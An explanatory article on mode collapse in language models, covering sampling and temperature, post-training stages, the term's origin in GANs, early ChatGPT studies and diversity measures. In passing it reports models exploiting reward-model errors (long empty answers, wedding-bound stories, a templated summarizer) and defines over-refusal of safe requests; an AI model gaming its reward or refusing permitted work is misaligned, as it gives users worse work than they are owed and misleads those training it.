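# Mode collapse in generative language models and why it limits useful outputs

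## How a language model's range of answers is set

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a generative model's output. When a prompt has many acceptable answers, a collapsed model gives the same one or few nearly every time. This matters most to people who want several different answers to one request, such as a novelist looking for plots, a team collecting ideas, or a researcher generating practice problems to train another model. The variety comes from probabilities, which several rounds of training alter before a model reaches the public.

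### From tokens to replies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the token picked is a special end marker.

Since each step has a probability, the whole reply has one too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw language models into assistants, writes the probability of a sequence as a product:

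P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to 1, and together they make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. Each time a user sends the prompt, the model draws one reply from this distribution, so one reply is very little evidence of how varied the replies can be.

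Suppose a user asks for a joke about coffee, and the model can give only five, A, B, C, D and E, with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. Joke A is about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. Over a hundred fresh conversations, about forty users would get joke A and about eight would get joke E. Five jokes keep the arithmetic simple, but a real output distribution covers an enormous number of strings, many of them the same joke in slightly different words.

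### Temperature

An operator can change the distribution during sampling, without further training, usually by setting a number called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, the exponent is 2, and squaring the five probabilities gives 0.1600, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0144 and 0.0064. These add up to 0.2658, so joke A's rescaled probability is 0.1600/0.2658, or about 0.60.

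| Joke | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) As T approaches zero, the probability of joke A approaches 1. People raise the temperature to sample many different completions of one prompt, as the web page *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the five jokes rank by probability or add a sixth joke.

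The table is a simplification, because software applies the temperature to each token rather than to the whole reply. Its figures are approximate unless each of the five jokes starts with a different token and has only one possible wording after that.

A second common control, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled all their models at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. On the coffee jokes, T = 0.6 would raise joke A to 0.54 and leave joke E at 0.04. Jokes A to D would then total 0.96, which is above 0.95, so top-p would remove joke E. A model's measured variety therefore depends partly on the sampling settings.

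### The base model

Developers start with a base model, a network trained only to predict text, most of it from the web. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in each document. If the same opening continues in different ways across documents, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the continuations. The spread of a base model's output therefore imitates the spread in its training text.

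Imitation has drawbacks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have information about the misconception, but it should not assert it as true in half of its answers on the subject. A base model also has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert notes that, given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web.

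Everything that developers do to the model after this point goes under the name of post-training.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with desired replies. The loss is the same as before, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the reply, so the model learns to answer users rather than predict what they will ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe that became standard in the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example replies to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. After two more stages of training, the result was InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

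Here the model learns to predict one good reply, token by token. If a contractor answered the coffee prompt with joke B, training raises the probability of joke B and lowers the combined probability of the other four, because the total stays at 1. The example doesn't show whether joke C would have been just as good, and it doesn't mark any reply as bad. Across many thousands of examples, the model also learns what the replies have in common, such as tone, length and layout.

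### Preference optimization

Preference optimization relies on the fact that picking the better of two jokes is easier than writing a good one. People, or now often other models, compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Models can be trained on these comparisons in two main ways.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by fitting a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number as the reply's score. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance that a person prefers the first reply is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when the first reply scores 1 higher, and 0.95 when it scores 3 higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit people's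 recorded choices as well as possible.

Then the language model generates its own replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Unlike SFT, this training scores each reply as a whole and gives the model negative feedback for low-scoring replies as well as positive feedback for high-scoring ones.

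The reward model only approximates what people want, and a strong optimizer exploits the errors in that approximation. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that help nobody and strings of rare tokens that happen to score well. RLHF therefore normally includes a constraint on the optimization.

### The KL penalty

The brake is a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model from which the reinforcement learning began. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

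D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here P is the distribution of the model in training, Q is that of the reference model, and the sum runs over all replies y. The divergence measures how much more probable the model in training makes its own replies than the reference model does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.

If the original probabilities of the five jokes are the reference, a model with the T = 0.5 probabilities has a divergence of 0.11, using natural logarithms. A model that always produces joke A has a divergence of 0.92, and one that always produces joke E has a divergence of 2.53, because E was rare in the reference. The measure is not symmetric. If P and Q are exchanged, a model that has dropped even one of the five jokes has an infinite divergence. RLHF normally uses the version in the formula, which penalizes a model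 heavily for producing text that was improbable under the reference model and much less for no longer producing text that was probable.

The software can't compute the sum over every possible reply, so it estimates the sum by taking replies the model has just generated and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models give them.

RLHF then maximizes

average reward − β · D(P ‖ Q)

where β is a number that the developers choose. Suppose the reward model gives joke A a score of 1 and the others 0. A model that stays at the reference distribution earns an average reward of 0.40 and pays no penalty. A model that always produces joke A earns 1 and pays 0.92β. With β at 0.1 this leaves about 0.91, far better than 0.40. With β at 1 it leaves only 0.08, and staying put is the better of the two. The true optimum lies between these extremes and has an exact formula, which a later section derives.

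According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and is also meant to preserve diversity and prevent a collapse onto single high-reward answers. Whether it does preserve diversity is a question for the theory of the penalized objective.

### Direct preference optimization

The same paper introduced the newer way of training on comparisons, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the recorded pairs directly and needs no separate reward model or sampling during training. For each reply in a pair, DPO computes how much the model has raised or lowered the reply's probability relative to the reference model, on a logarithmic scale. It then subtracts the rejected reply's change from the preferred reply's change and multiplies the result by β. This value replaces the difference in reward.

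Suppose a rater preferred joke A to joke B, and the model has moved A from 0.40 to 0.50 and B from 0.25 to 0.20. These shifts correspond to a 61% chance that a person prefers A if β = 1, but only 51% if β = 0.1. Training keeps raising A relative to B in both cases, because the recorded choice was A, but with the smaller β the model can move much further before the loss levels off. A small β therefore allows more drift in DPO, as it does in RLHF.

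### Verifiable-reward training

For some tasks, a program can judge the model's answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024), a fully open post-training recipe, gave this approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, and a checker gives a positive reward if the answer is correct and zero if it is not. If the problem is to add up all primes below 20, the checker extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests.

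During training, the model samples several answers to each problem, and an update makes the correct ones more probable. This is repeated on the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. If the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them because there are no right and wrong answers to compare. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

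A program can check whether a joke has exactly two sentences, but not whether it is funny. Lambert and colleagues trained on format instructions of this kind. If jokes A and D both comply, they earn the same reward, so the reward provides no information about whether the model should keep producing both.

A correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and developers of reasoning models often drop the KL penalty at this stage so that the model can move further from where it began. The Olmo 3 models are an example, and their developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The Olmo 3 figures below come from Karouzos and colleagues, who used the 7-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The figures for the two older recipes come from their developers' papers.

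| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 prompts | about 939,000 prompts | about 2.3 million reasoning traces |
| Preference optimization | RLHF: 33,000 prompts for the reward model, 31,000 for PPO | DPO: about 354,000 comparisons | DPO: about 200,000 pairs |
| Verifiable rewards | none | mathematics and format instructions | about 105,000 prompts, no KL penalty |

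This sequence is a convention, and some developers depart from it. Olmo 3 also comes in "RL-Zero" versions, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. By 2026 several laboratories had added a last step called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They first train a set of specialist models, in coding or mathematics for instance. A single student model then generates text and is trained on the probabilities that the specialists assign to its tokens. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4, though he adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the method.

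Each of these stages can change both how good the replies are and how probability is spread across them. Training might replace all five coffee jokes with funnier ones and leave the probabilities at 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. Or, if joke A is the funniest, training might keep the same jokes and raise A's probability from 0.40 to 0.95. The average joke gets better in both cases, and a user who asks only once can't tell which change occurred.

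## What counts as mode collapse

Checking whether training has narrowed a model's replies requires collecting many of them and comparing their variety with the variety they should have. Researchers first did this for image generators, and the term mode collapse comes from their work.

### Origin in image generation

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image, either from the generator or from a collection of real ones, and estimates whether it is real. If training succeeds, the generator's images become as realistic and varied as the real ones.

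Generators in generative adversarial networks (GANs) often failed to reproduce the variety of their training data. The discriminator judged images one at a time, so a generator could do well by turning every list of random numbers into much the same convincing picture. The 2014 paper that introduced GANs warned of this failure and called it "the Helvetica scenario". Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) described complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. A generator might produce many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog. In one toy example with several separate clusters of data, the generator covered one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it. Goodfellow wrote that mode collapse often limited GANs to tasks where a few distinct outputs were enough, such as drawing a picture to fit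 a caption.

Researchers then built a test to count the missing modes. Each image in the stacked MNIST dataset combines three handwritten digits, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in the generated images so that researchers can count how many combinations appear. *VEEGAN* (2017) reported that DCGAN, a widely used design, produced 99 of the 1,000, and that its own method produced 150. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) then gave the discriminator two images at once, both real or both generated. Repetition is much easier to detect in a pair than in a single image, and with this small change a DCGAN produced all 1,000 combinations.

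Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) also reached 1,000 modes in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* by scoring each generated image relative to a real one. The classic objective, with the same two stabilizing penalties, reached 693. Mode collapse in GANs therefore depended heavily on how the discriminator judged images.

Lin and colleagues noted that researchers had no agreed definition of mode collapse and used the term for two different problems. A generator trained on animal pictures might never produce a lizard, or it might turn two very different lists of random numbers into the same picture of a lizard. Either can happen without the other. Only the first problem has a clear counterpart in language models, where the randomness comes from picking tokens rather than from a list of numbers at the start.

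### Language models in 2022 and 2023

The early evidence on language models comes from OpenAI models from 2023 and before, several generations older than those in use in 2026. It now matters mainly for how the term came into use and for the disputes it started.

In November 2022 a researcher who writes as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, borrowed the term from GANs for the essay *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The essay compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. When the request was worded differently, the tuned model's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. An even spread would give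 each number about 1%.

People are also bad at picking numbers at random, so a model that imitates them should pick unevenly too. To rule out this explanation, janus rewrote the prompt so that the number came from a fair die, and text-davinci-002 then favoured the highest number. It produced a fairly flat distribution only when the prompt looked like a Python session.

The essay also covered ordinary text. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often giving individual tokens a probability above 99%. When janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the text usually drifted back to the same ending, in one case word for word. janus called these endings attractors.

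Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described a model that a team there had accidentally trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story it wrote led to a wedding party, though the team had tried only openings from a collection of fiction. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. janus retold this anecdote from memory.

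In the essay's original title, janus blamed RLHF for mode collapse. Within the month, janus added a correction saying that several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, a form of SFT. The observations of narrow output stood, but most no longer counted as evidence about RLHF. Apart from the wedding stories, the essay's clearest example of a model trained against a reward was an OpenAI summarizer. It had been over-optimized against its reward model and summarized posts using one template, with the same misspellings each time.

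In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones. The post also revisited janus's test of text-davinci-002 on a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which the narrator kept walking out. The older davinci model gave similar results. Somebody left in six of its ten continuations, and three others fell into endless repetition. This last result is weak because the author sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which reduces variety on its own. In the coffee joke example, that setting would raise the probability of joke A from 0.40 to 0.79.

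Conjecture's post treated mode collapse as a drop in entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, and measured it on the next token. A commenter objected that the wedding stories might not count as collapsed by this measure. A grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves to choose from, all of which lead to a win. Likewise, a model can have many options at every token while every path leads to a wedding. The two posts therefore disagreed partly about what to count as mode collapse.

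Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, counted whole jokes. Between January and March 2023 they asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in ten different wordings, starting a new conversation each time, and received 1,008 jokes. Removing exact duplicates left 348. Removing opening phrases such as "How about this one" and differences in formatting left 128. After they grouped jokes that used the same pun in slightly different words, 25 jokes accounted for over 90% of the collection. The most common, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times, and the top four made up about half of the replies.

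All 25 jokes already existed and are easy to find on the web. Reciting known jokes is memorization, which differs from mode collapse because a model could recite thousands of them. The researchers also couldn't determine which stage of training was responsible, because they had no access to earlier versions of ChatGPT.

### The three choices in a definition

Mode collapse occurs when a model's output distribution concentrates on far fewer kinds of reply than a stated target distribution contains. Applying this definition requires choosing the target distribution, a rule for when two replies are of the same kind, and a scope, which may be one prompt, many prompts or many models.

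Lin and colleagues put the comparison with a target into a formula. A model Q shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse against a target P if there is some set S of outputs for which

P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε, with ε smaller than δ.

Collapse is severe when δ is large and ε is small. If the target is the five coffee jokes at their original probabilities, a model that always produces joke A shows (0, 0.60)-mode collapse, because it never produces the other four jokes, which make up 0.60 of the target. Collapse is much milder with the T = 0.5 probabilities, where the total for jokes C, D and E falls from 0.35 to about 0.16.

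The formula can detect a difference between generators that a plain distance between distributions can miss. Lin and colleagues describe two generators that are equally far from their target. One never produces a certain fifth of the target, while the other produces all of it but makes half of it too rare.

For a GAN, the target is the collection of training images. For a language model, there are several possible targets. janus used the base model and, for the die, also the rule that every face is equally likely. Other researchers use human answers. The base model is an awkward target for an assistant because some of its variety is replies that no user wants, such as answering a question with more questions. Post-training removes these on purpose, so it would be odd to count their absence as damage.

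In the joke study, the number of different jokes depends on the rule for sameness. The 1,008 replies contain 348 different jokes if a change in any character makes a joke different, and far fewer if only a change in the pun does. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the rule should depend on the task. They sort tasks into eight kinds and ask whether a user would find two replies meaningfully different.

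| Kind of task | Example | What makes two replies different |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing: replies should agree |
| Several correct answers | Any one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | Another result |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method |
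| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another approach |
| Facts about society or history | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot, genre or setting |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view |

To check these rules, 22 people labelled 105 pairs of replies as the same or different. Half of them saw the rule for the task, and the other half were told only to mark pairs that a user would find meaningfully different. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the rules fit ordinary judgement well. Agreement between people was lower on more creative tasks, with 99% of labels matching on questions with one correct answer and 74% on creative writing, where guessing would give about 50%. The study had only 15 pairs for each kind of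 task and left out mathematics problems. Even so, sameness seems hardest to define for jokes and stories, which people most often call collapsed.

The scope matters because a model can give varied replies across prompts without giving varied replies to any one prompt, and vice versa. Given a hundred different story openings, a model might have one fixed plot for each, which gives a hundred different stories but nothing new to a user who tries the same opening twice. Or it might have dozens of plots for each opening, all ending in a wedding. *Generative AI mode collapse* applies the term to patterns across many prompts, including the recognizable style of chatbot prose and the tendency of some models to steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme. A user can't detect these patterns from the replies to a single prompt, and they count as mode collapse only if "the same kind" means the same style.

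The widest scope covers several models. If one model always gives joke A and another always gives joke B, both have collapsed, but people who use both get two jokes. If ten models all share the original five probabilities, none has collapsed against that target, but a user gains nothing by consulting all ten. Jain and colleagues distinguish the two problems and study sameness within one model. They suggest that reducing it may also reduce sameness between models, which goes by names such as "algorithmic monoculture" and "artificial hivemind".

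### Too much variety

A model can also err by being more varied than its target, which is called over-dispersion. Suppose 90% of a group would answer "yes" to a survey question. A model that imitates the group but answers "yes" only half the time is too varied, and it is at least as wrong as one that always answers "yes".

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use one definition for both errors. They ask how often two independent replies to the same prompt match, and call this the collision probability. Their collision ratio R is

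R = (probability that two replies from the model match) / (probability that two replies from the target match)

An R of 1 means the model has the right amount of variety, above 1 means mode collapse, and below 1 means over-dispersion. For the coffee jokes, two draws from the original distribution match with probability 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.12² + 0.08², or about 0.27. R is about 1.6 for a model with the T = 0.5 probabilities, about 3.8 for one that always produces joke A, and 0.75 for one that gives all five jokes equal probability. Where exact matches are too rare to count, the same formula works with each pair scored for similarity from 0 to 1.

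The ratio doesn't measure which replies are more likely, so a model with the probabilities of jokes A and E swapped would still score exactly 1.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the model's answers were supposed to match the spread of answers from real people in that group. Before any further training, two answers from the same model matched more often than the answers of two real respondents in three of the models, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The smaller Qwen model came closest to the human level.

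The same models then wrote Python programs, which the researchers compared with programs that people had submitted as correct solutions. They compared only the structure of the code, ignoring comments and variable names. The median ratios for code ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Gemma models varied less than the human programs, while those from both Qwen models varied more. The larger Qwen model was therefore collapsed on surveys but over-dispersed on code.

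In the code comparison, the human programs were all correct, but the model's programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the model's extra variety may consist of mistakes. Even so, the claim that a model has mode collapse is incomplete unless it names the task and the target.

### Four test prompts

When a user asks "What is 17 + 25?", the target puts all its probability on 42, so a model that always answers 42 has an R of exactly 1 and has not collapsed. If the user also asks for the working, the kinds of reply could be different methods of addition. A model that always uses the same method might then have collapsed in that respect, though its answer should still always be 42.

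A request to flip a coin has an equally clear target, with half the probability on heads and half on tails. If a model answers "heads" 90% of the time, two of its replies match with probability 0.82, compared with 0.50 for a fair coin, so R is 1.64. The fault is visible only in the distribution of replies, since each reply is acceptable by itself.

A request for a joke has no obvious target. Jentzsch and Kersting's counts for the five most common jokes imply that two separate requests to ChatGPT in early 2023 would have produced the same joke at least 7% of the time. Two people would probably match less often, but the study had no human comparison, so it gives only the numerator of R. The target also depends on the purpose of the request. The model's funniest joke may be best for someone who wants one joke, but someone who wants ten for a party needs different ones. Most people would still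 call 25 jokes too few, which is reasonable if they say whether they are comparing ChatGPT with a person, a joke book or the web.

The last prompt is a question about whether some claim is true, and the model assigns the claim an 80% probability. If the model samples its answer as a base model would, it might produce "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "No" in the other 20%. Christiano replied to janus that an assistant is instead meant to answer "Probably" every time. The output then no longer varies, but it still conveys the uncertainty in words. A user who asks once learns much more from "Probably" than from a random "No".

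If the model instead answered "Yes" every time, its R would be the same as if it answered "Probably" every time, because any two replies would match in both cases. The fault would be overconfidence, which counting different replies cannot detect. The right distribution also depends on the request. If a user asks the model to play a random member of a population in which 80% believe the claim, it should answer "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, and answering "Probably" every time would be mode collapse.

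Christiano's argument applies to questions of fact but hardly to stories or party jokes. He accepted that the behaviour is undesirable for some purposes and thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model. His argument does answer part of the complaint about "are bugs real?", because a model can reasonably give the same answer to that question every time, but the answer it gave was wrong, since bugs are real.

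### Problems that resemble mode collapse

A low temperature also makes replies more alike, but a user can undo it. If a model has the T = 0.5 probabilities for the coffee jokes, sampling it at T = 2 restores the original probabilities exactly. Suppose instead that training has left joke A at 0.96 and the other four at 0.01 each. At T = 2, joke A falls to 0.71 and the others rise to 0.07 each. Joke B used to be three times as common as joke E, but no temperature can restore that ratio because the two jokes now have equal probabilities.

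janus tried this on text-davinci-002. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference to the reply about bugs. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into nonsense, although until it did so, it stayed close to the usual answer. The gap between the favourite token and all the others was so large that nonsense became likely before the sensible alternatives did. *Generative AI mode collapse* goes further and describes the distribution as the same at all temperatures, which is an exaggeration, as the nonsense at 1.9 shows. Christiano was less convinced that anything unusual had happened. He thought that fine-tuning mostly sharpens the probabilities, much as a lower temperature would, and does something only slightly more sophisticated besides.

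Some researchers also use "mode collapse" to describe loops, which can cause confusion. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the term for a single long text that starts repeating itself or gradually loses variety. It attributes the problem to the model's internal activity getting stuck in a small region as the text grows, and proposes weakening the internal patterns that reinforce themselves. This is a different problem from a lack of variety between texts, because a model can give every user the same joke without looping, and a model that loops on a different sentence each time may still produce very varied texts. Loops can also occur without post-training, as when davinci, a base model, got stuck repeating a few sentences in Conjecture's test.

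Over-refusal means declining requests that are safe to answer, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program on a computer. It can overlap with mode collapse, since a model that answers hundreds of harmless questions with the same stock apology has also lost variety across prompts. But declining a safe request is over-refusal however the model words it, and a model can repeat the same correct instructions every time without refusing anything.

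The most similar-sounding term is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When each model in a series trains on text generated by the one before it, rare kinds of text gradually disappear. For example, suppose the training data for a second model consist of ten coffee jokes drawn from the first. Joke E has a probability of 0.08, so there is a 43% chance (0.92^10) that it appears nowhere among the ten. The second model would then have no example of joke E to learn from, and neither would any later model trained only on its output. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur in a single model that has never trained on generated text.

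## How the variety of outputs is measured

Researchers often measure variety by collecting 16 or 50 replies to the same prompt and comparing them. There are several methods of comparison, and they can give opposite results for the same set of replies.

### Counting kinds of reply

When replies fall into clear kinds, the usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p · log(p)

Here p is the probability of each kind of reply, and the sum runs over all kinds. Entropy is zero if every reply is of the same kind, and it rises as probability spreads more evenly. At their original probabilities, the five coffee jokes have an entropy of 1.45, using natural logarithms. Raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of kinds, which is how many equally likely kinds would have the same entropy. For the five jokes, this number is about 4.3. If training raises joke A's probability to 0.85 and the other four shrink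 in proportion, the effective number falls to about 1.9, even though the model can still produce all five.

Two jokes with a probability of 0.5 each have an effective number of 2, but a distribution dominated by one joke can have nearly the same effective number. Reporting the share of the most common kind as well helps to distinguish the two cases. Small samples also cause errors. A joke with a probability of 0.01 is missing from about 60% of samples of 50 replies, so entropy estimated from a sample tends to be too low.

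Entropy also depends on the rule for deciding when two replies are of the same kind. NoveltyBench, a benchmark that Yiming Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a classifier trained on human judgements of whether two answers are equivalent. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the classifier and describes how to count distinct answers with it. A program goes through the answers in order, keeps each one only if it isn't equivalent to any answer already kept, and then counts the answers it kept.

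The number of distinct answers can depend on the order in which the program processes them. For example, the classifier may label answer 1 as equivalent to 2, and 2 as equivalent to 3, but not 1 as equivalent to 3. The program then keeps two answers if it starts from answer 1, but only one if it starts from answer 2. The count also doesn't reflect how often each answer appears, so 49 copies of joke A and one of joke B count as two distinct answers, just as 25 of each would.

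### Comparing words and meanings

Other measures don't require sorting replies into kinds. The simplest divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of replies by the total number of n-grams. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, so they score 0.67. "Time is a river" and "hours flow like water" share no two-word runs, so they score 1, although both compare time to moving water.

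N-gram counts detect stock phrases and copied sentences well. But longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the score whatever the texts are about. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used a version that compares the number of different n-grams with the number expected from a random draw.

Researchers compare the meanings of texts using sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space, and texts with related meanings get similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their directions are identical and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of replies measures how varied the replies are in meaning.

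Variety in wording and variety in meaning can change in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues had one of the Olmo 3 models write stories, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 after post-training, but the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only n-grams would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

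Embeddings don't capture disagreement well. "The tax will help the poor" and "the tax will hurt the poor" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so an embedding model is likely to place them close together. An inference classifier handles such pairs better because it estimates whether one statement implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Averaging its results over pairs of replies shows whether a model takes different positions on a question. But Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions they found came from a real range of views or from incoherence. The method is also of little use for jokes, since different jokes seldom contradict each other.

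### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, turns pairwise similarities into an effective number. For n replies, the similarities form a table K with n rows and n columns, in which each reply has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing every entry by n and computing the eigenvalues of the result gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that add up to 1. These take the place of the probabilities in the entropy formula:

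Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ · log(λᵢ) )

Suppose three of four replies are identical and the fourth is unrelated. K then has a 3-by-3 block of 1s for the identical replies, a 1 on the diagonal for the fourth, and 0s everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 3, 1, 0 and 0, which become 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0 after division by four. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the score is exp(0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386), or about 1.75. The score is below 2 because one kind of reply is three times as common as the other.

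The score takes degrees of similarity into account, so nobody has to decide whether two replies are the same. If the three matching replies are instead paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the score rises to 2.18. Small differences can therefore add up to what looks like an extra kind of reply. The score also depends on how accurate the similarities in the table are, and these usually come from embeddings.

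### One prompt or many

All these measures depend on which replies are scored together. To measure variety per prompt, researchers sample several replies to each prompt, score each set separately and average the scores. To measure variety across prompts, they take one reply to each of many prompts and score them as a single set.

Pooling replies to different prompts before measuring their variety can hide mode collapse. If 50 replies to each of 100 prompts go into a single set, about 99% of the pairs in that set are answers to different prompts and will differ in topic, however repetitive the model is on each prompt.

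### Variety among acceptable replies

Suppose a base model makes sixteen attempts to add up the primes below 20. Eight attempts use the same method and reach the correct total, 77, while the other eight each reach a different wrong total. After training, all sixteen attempts use that method and reach 77. Most measures would show a large loss of variety, even though the user has lost only wrong answers.

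Karouzos and colleagues computed the average embedding distance twice, once over all the outputs and once over only the correct ones. The difference between the two results reflects the variety of the errors, while any fall in the average distance between correct outputs is real narrowing. In the Olmo 3 models, this narrowing made up 83% of the total fall on a set of instructions with checkable constraints, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

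Stories and slogans have no answer key, so their quality has to be judged another way. Liu and colleagues use a measure called diversity coverage, which adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible for that number of answers. They asked 18 open models to list as many answers as possible, up to 50, to each of 1,000 real user prompts. The best model on average was one of the smallest, an OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters. On the test prompts, the best overall model gave 42.6 distinct answers, compared with 27.8 for models picked at random. But its answers had an average quality score of 3.0, compared with 3.7 for the random picks, so counting distinct answers alone would have exaggerated its lead. The quality scores came from a reward model, which may underrate good but unusual answers.

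### Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to measure how much models repeat themselves and each other on real user requests. The researchers selected 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to identify 26,070 that allow several good answers. They called this set Infinity-Chat. About 58% of its queries ask for creative content and 15% for ideas, and a query can belong to more than one category.

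The main experiment used 100 of these queries, including requests for a motto, a birthday message and a metaphor involving time. Three people checked each query, and 89 were judged open-ended by at least two of them. In 19% of ratings, the rater thought a query had fewer than three reasonable answers, so even a good set of answers to some queries would include repeats.

More than 70 models answered each query 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The main results cover 25 of them. For each model and query, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of replies. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while replies to different queries had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

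Larger models were often more repetitive. The share of queries above 0.8 was 24% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 74% for the one with 72 billion. The study did not measure quality, so bad answers may account for part of the small model's variety.

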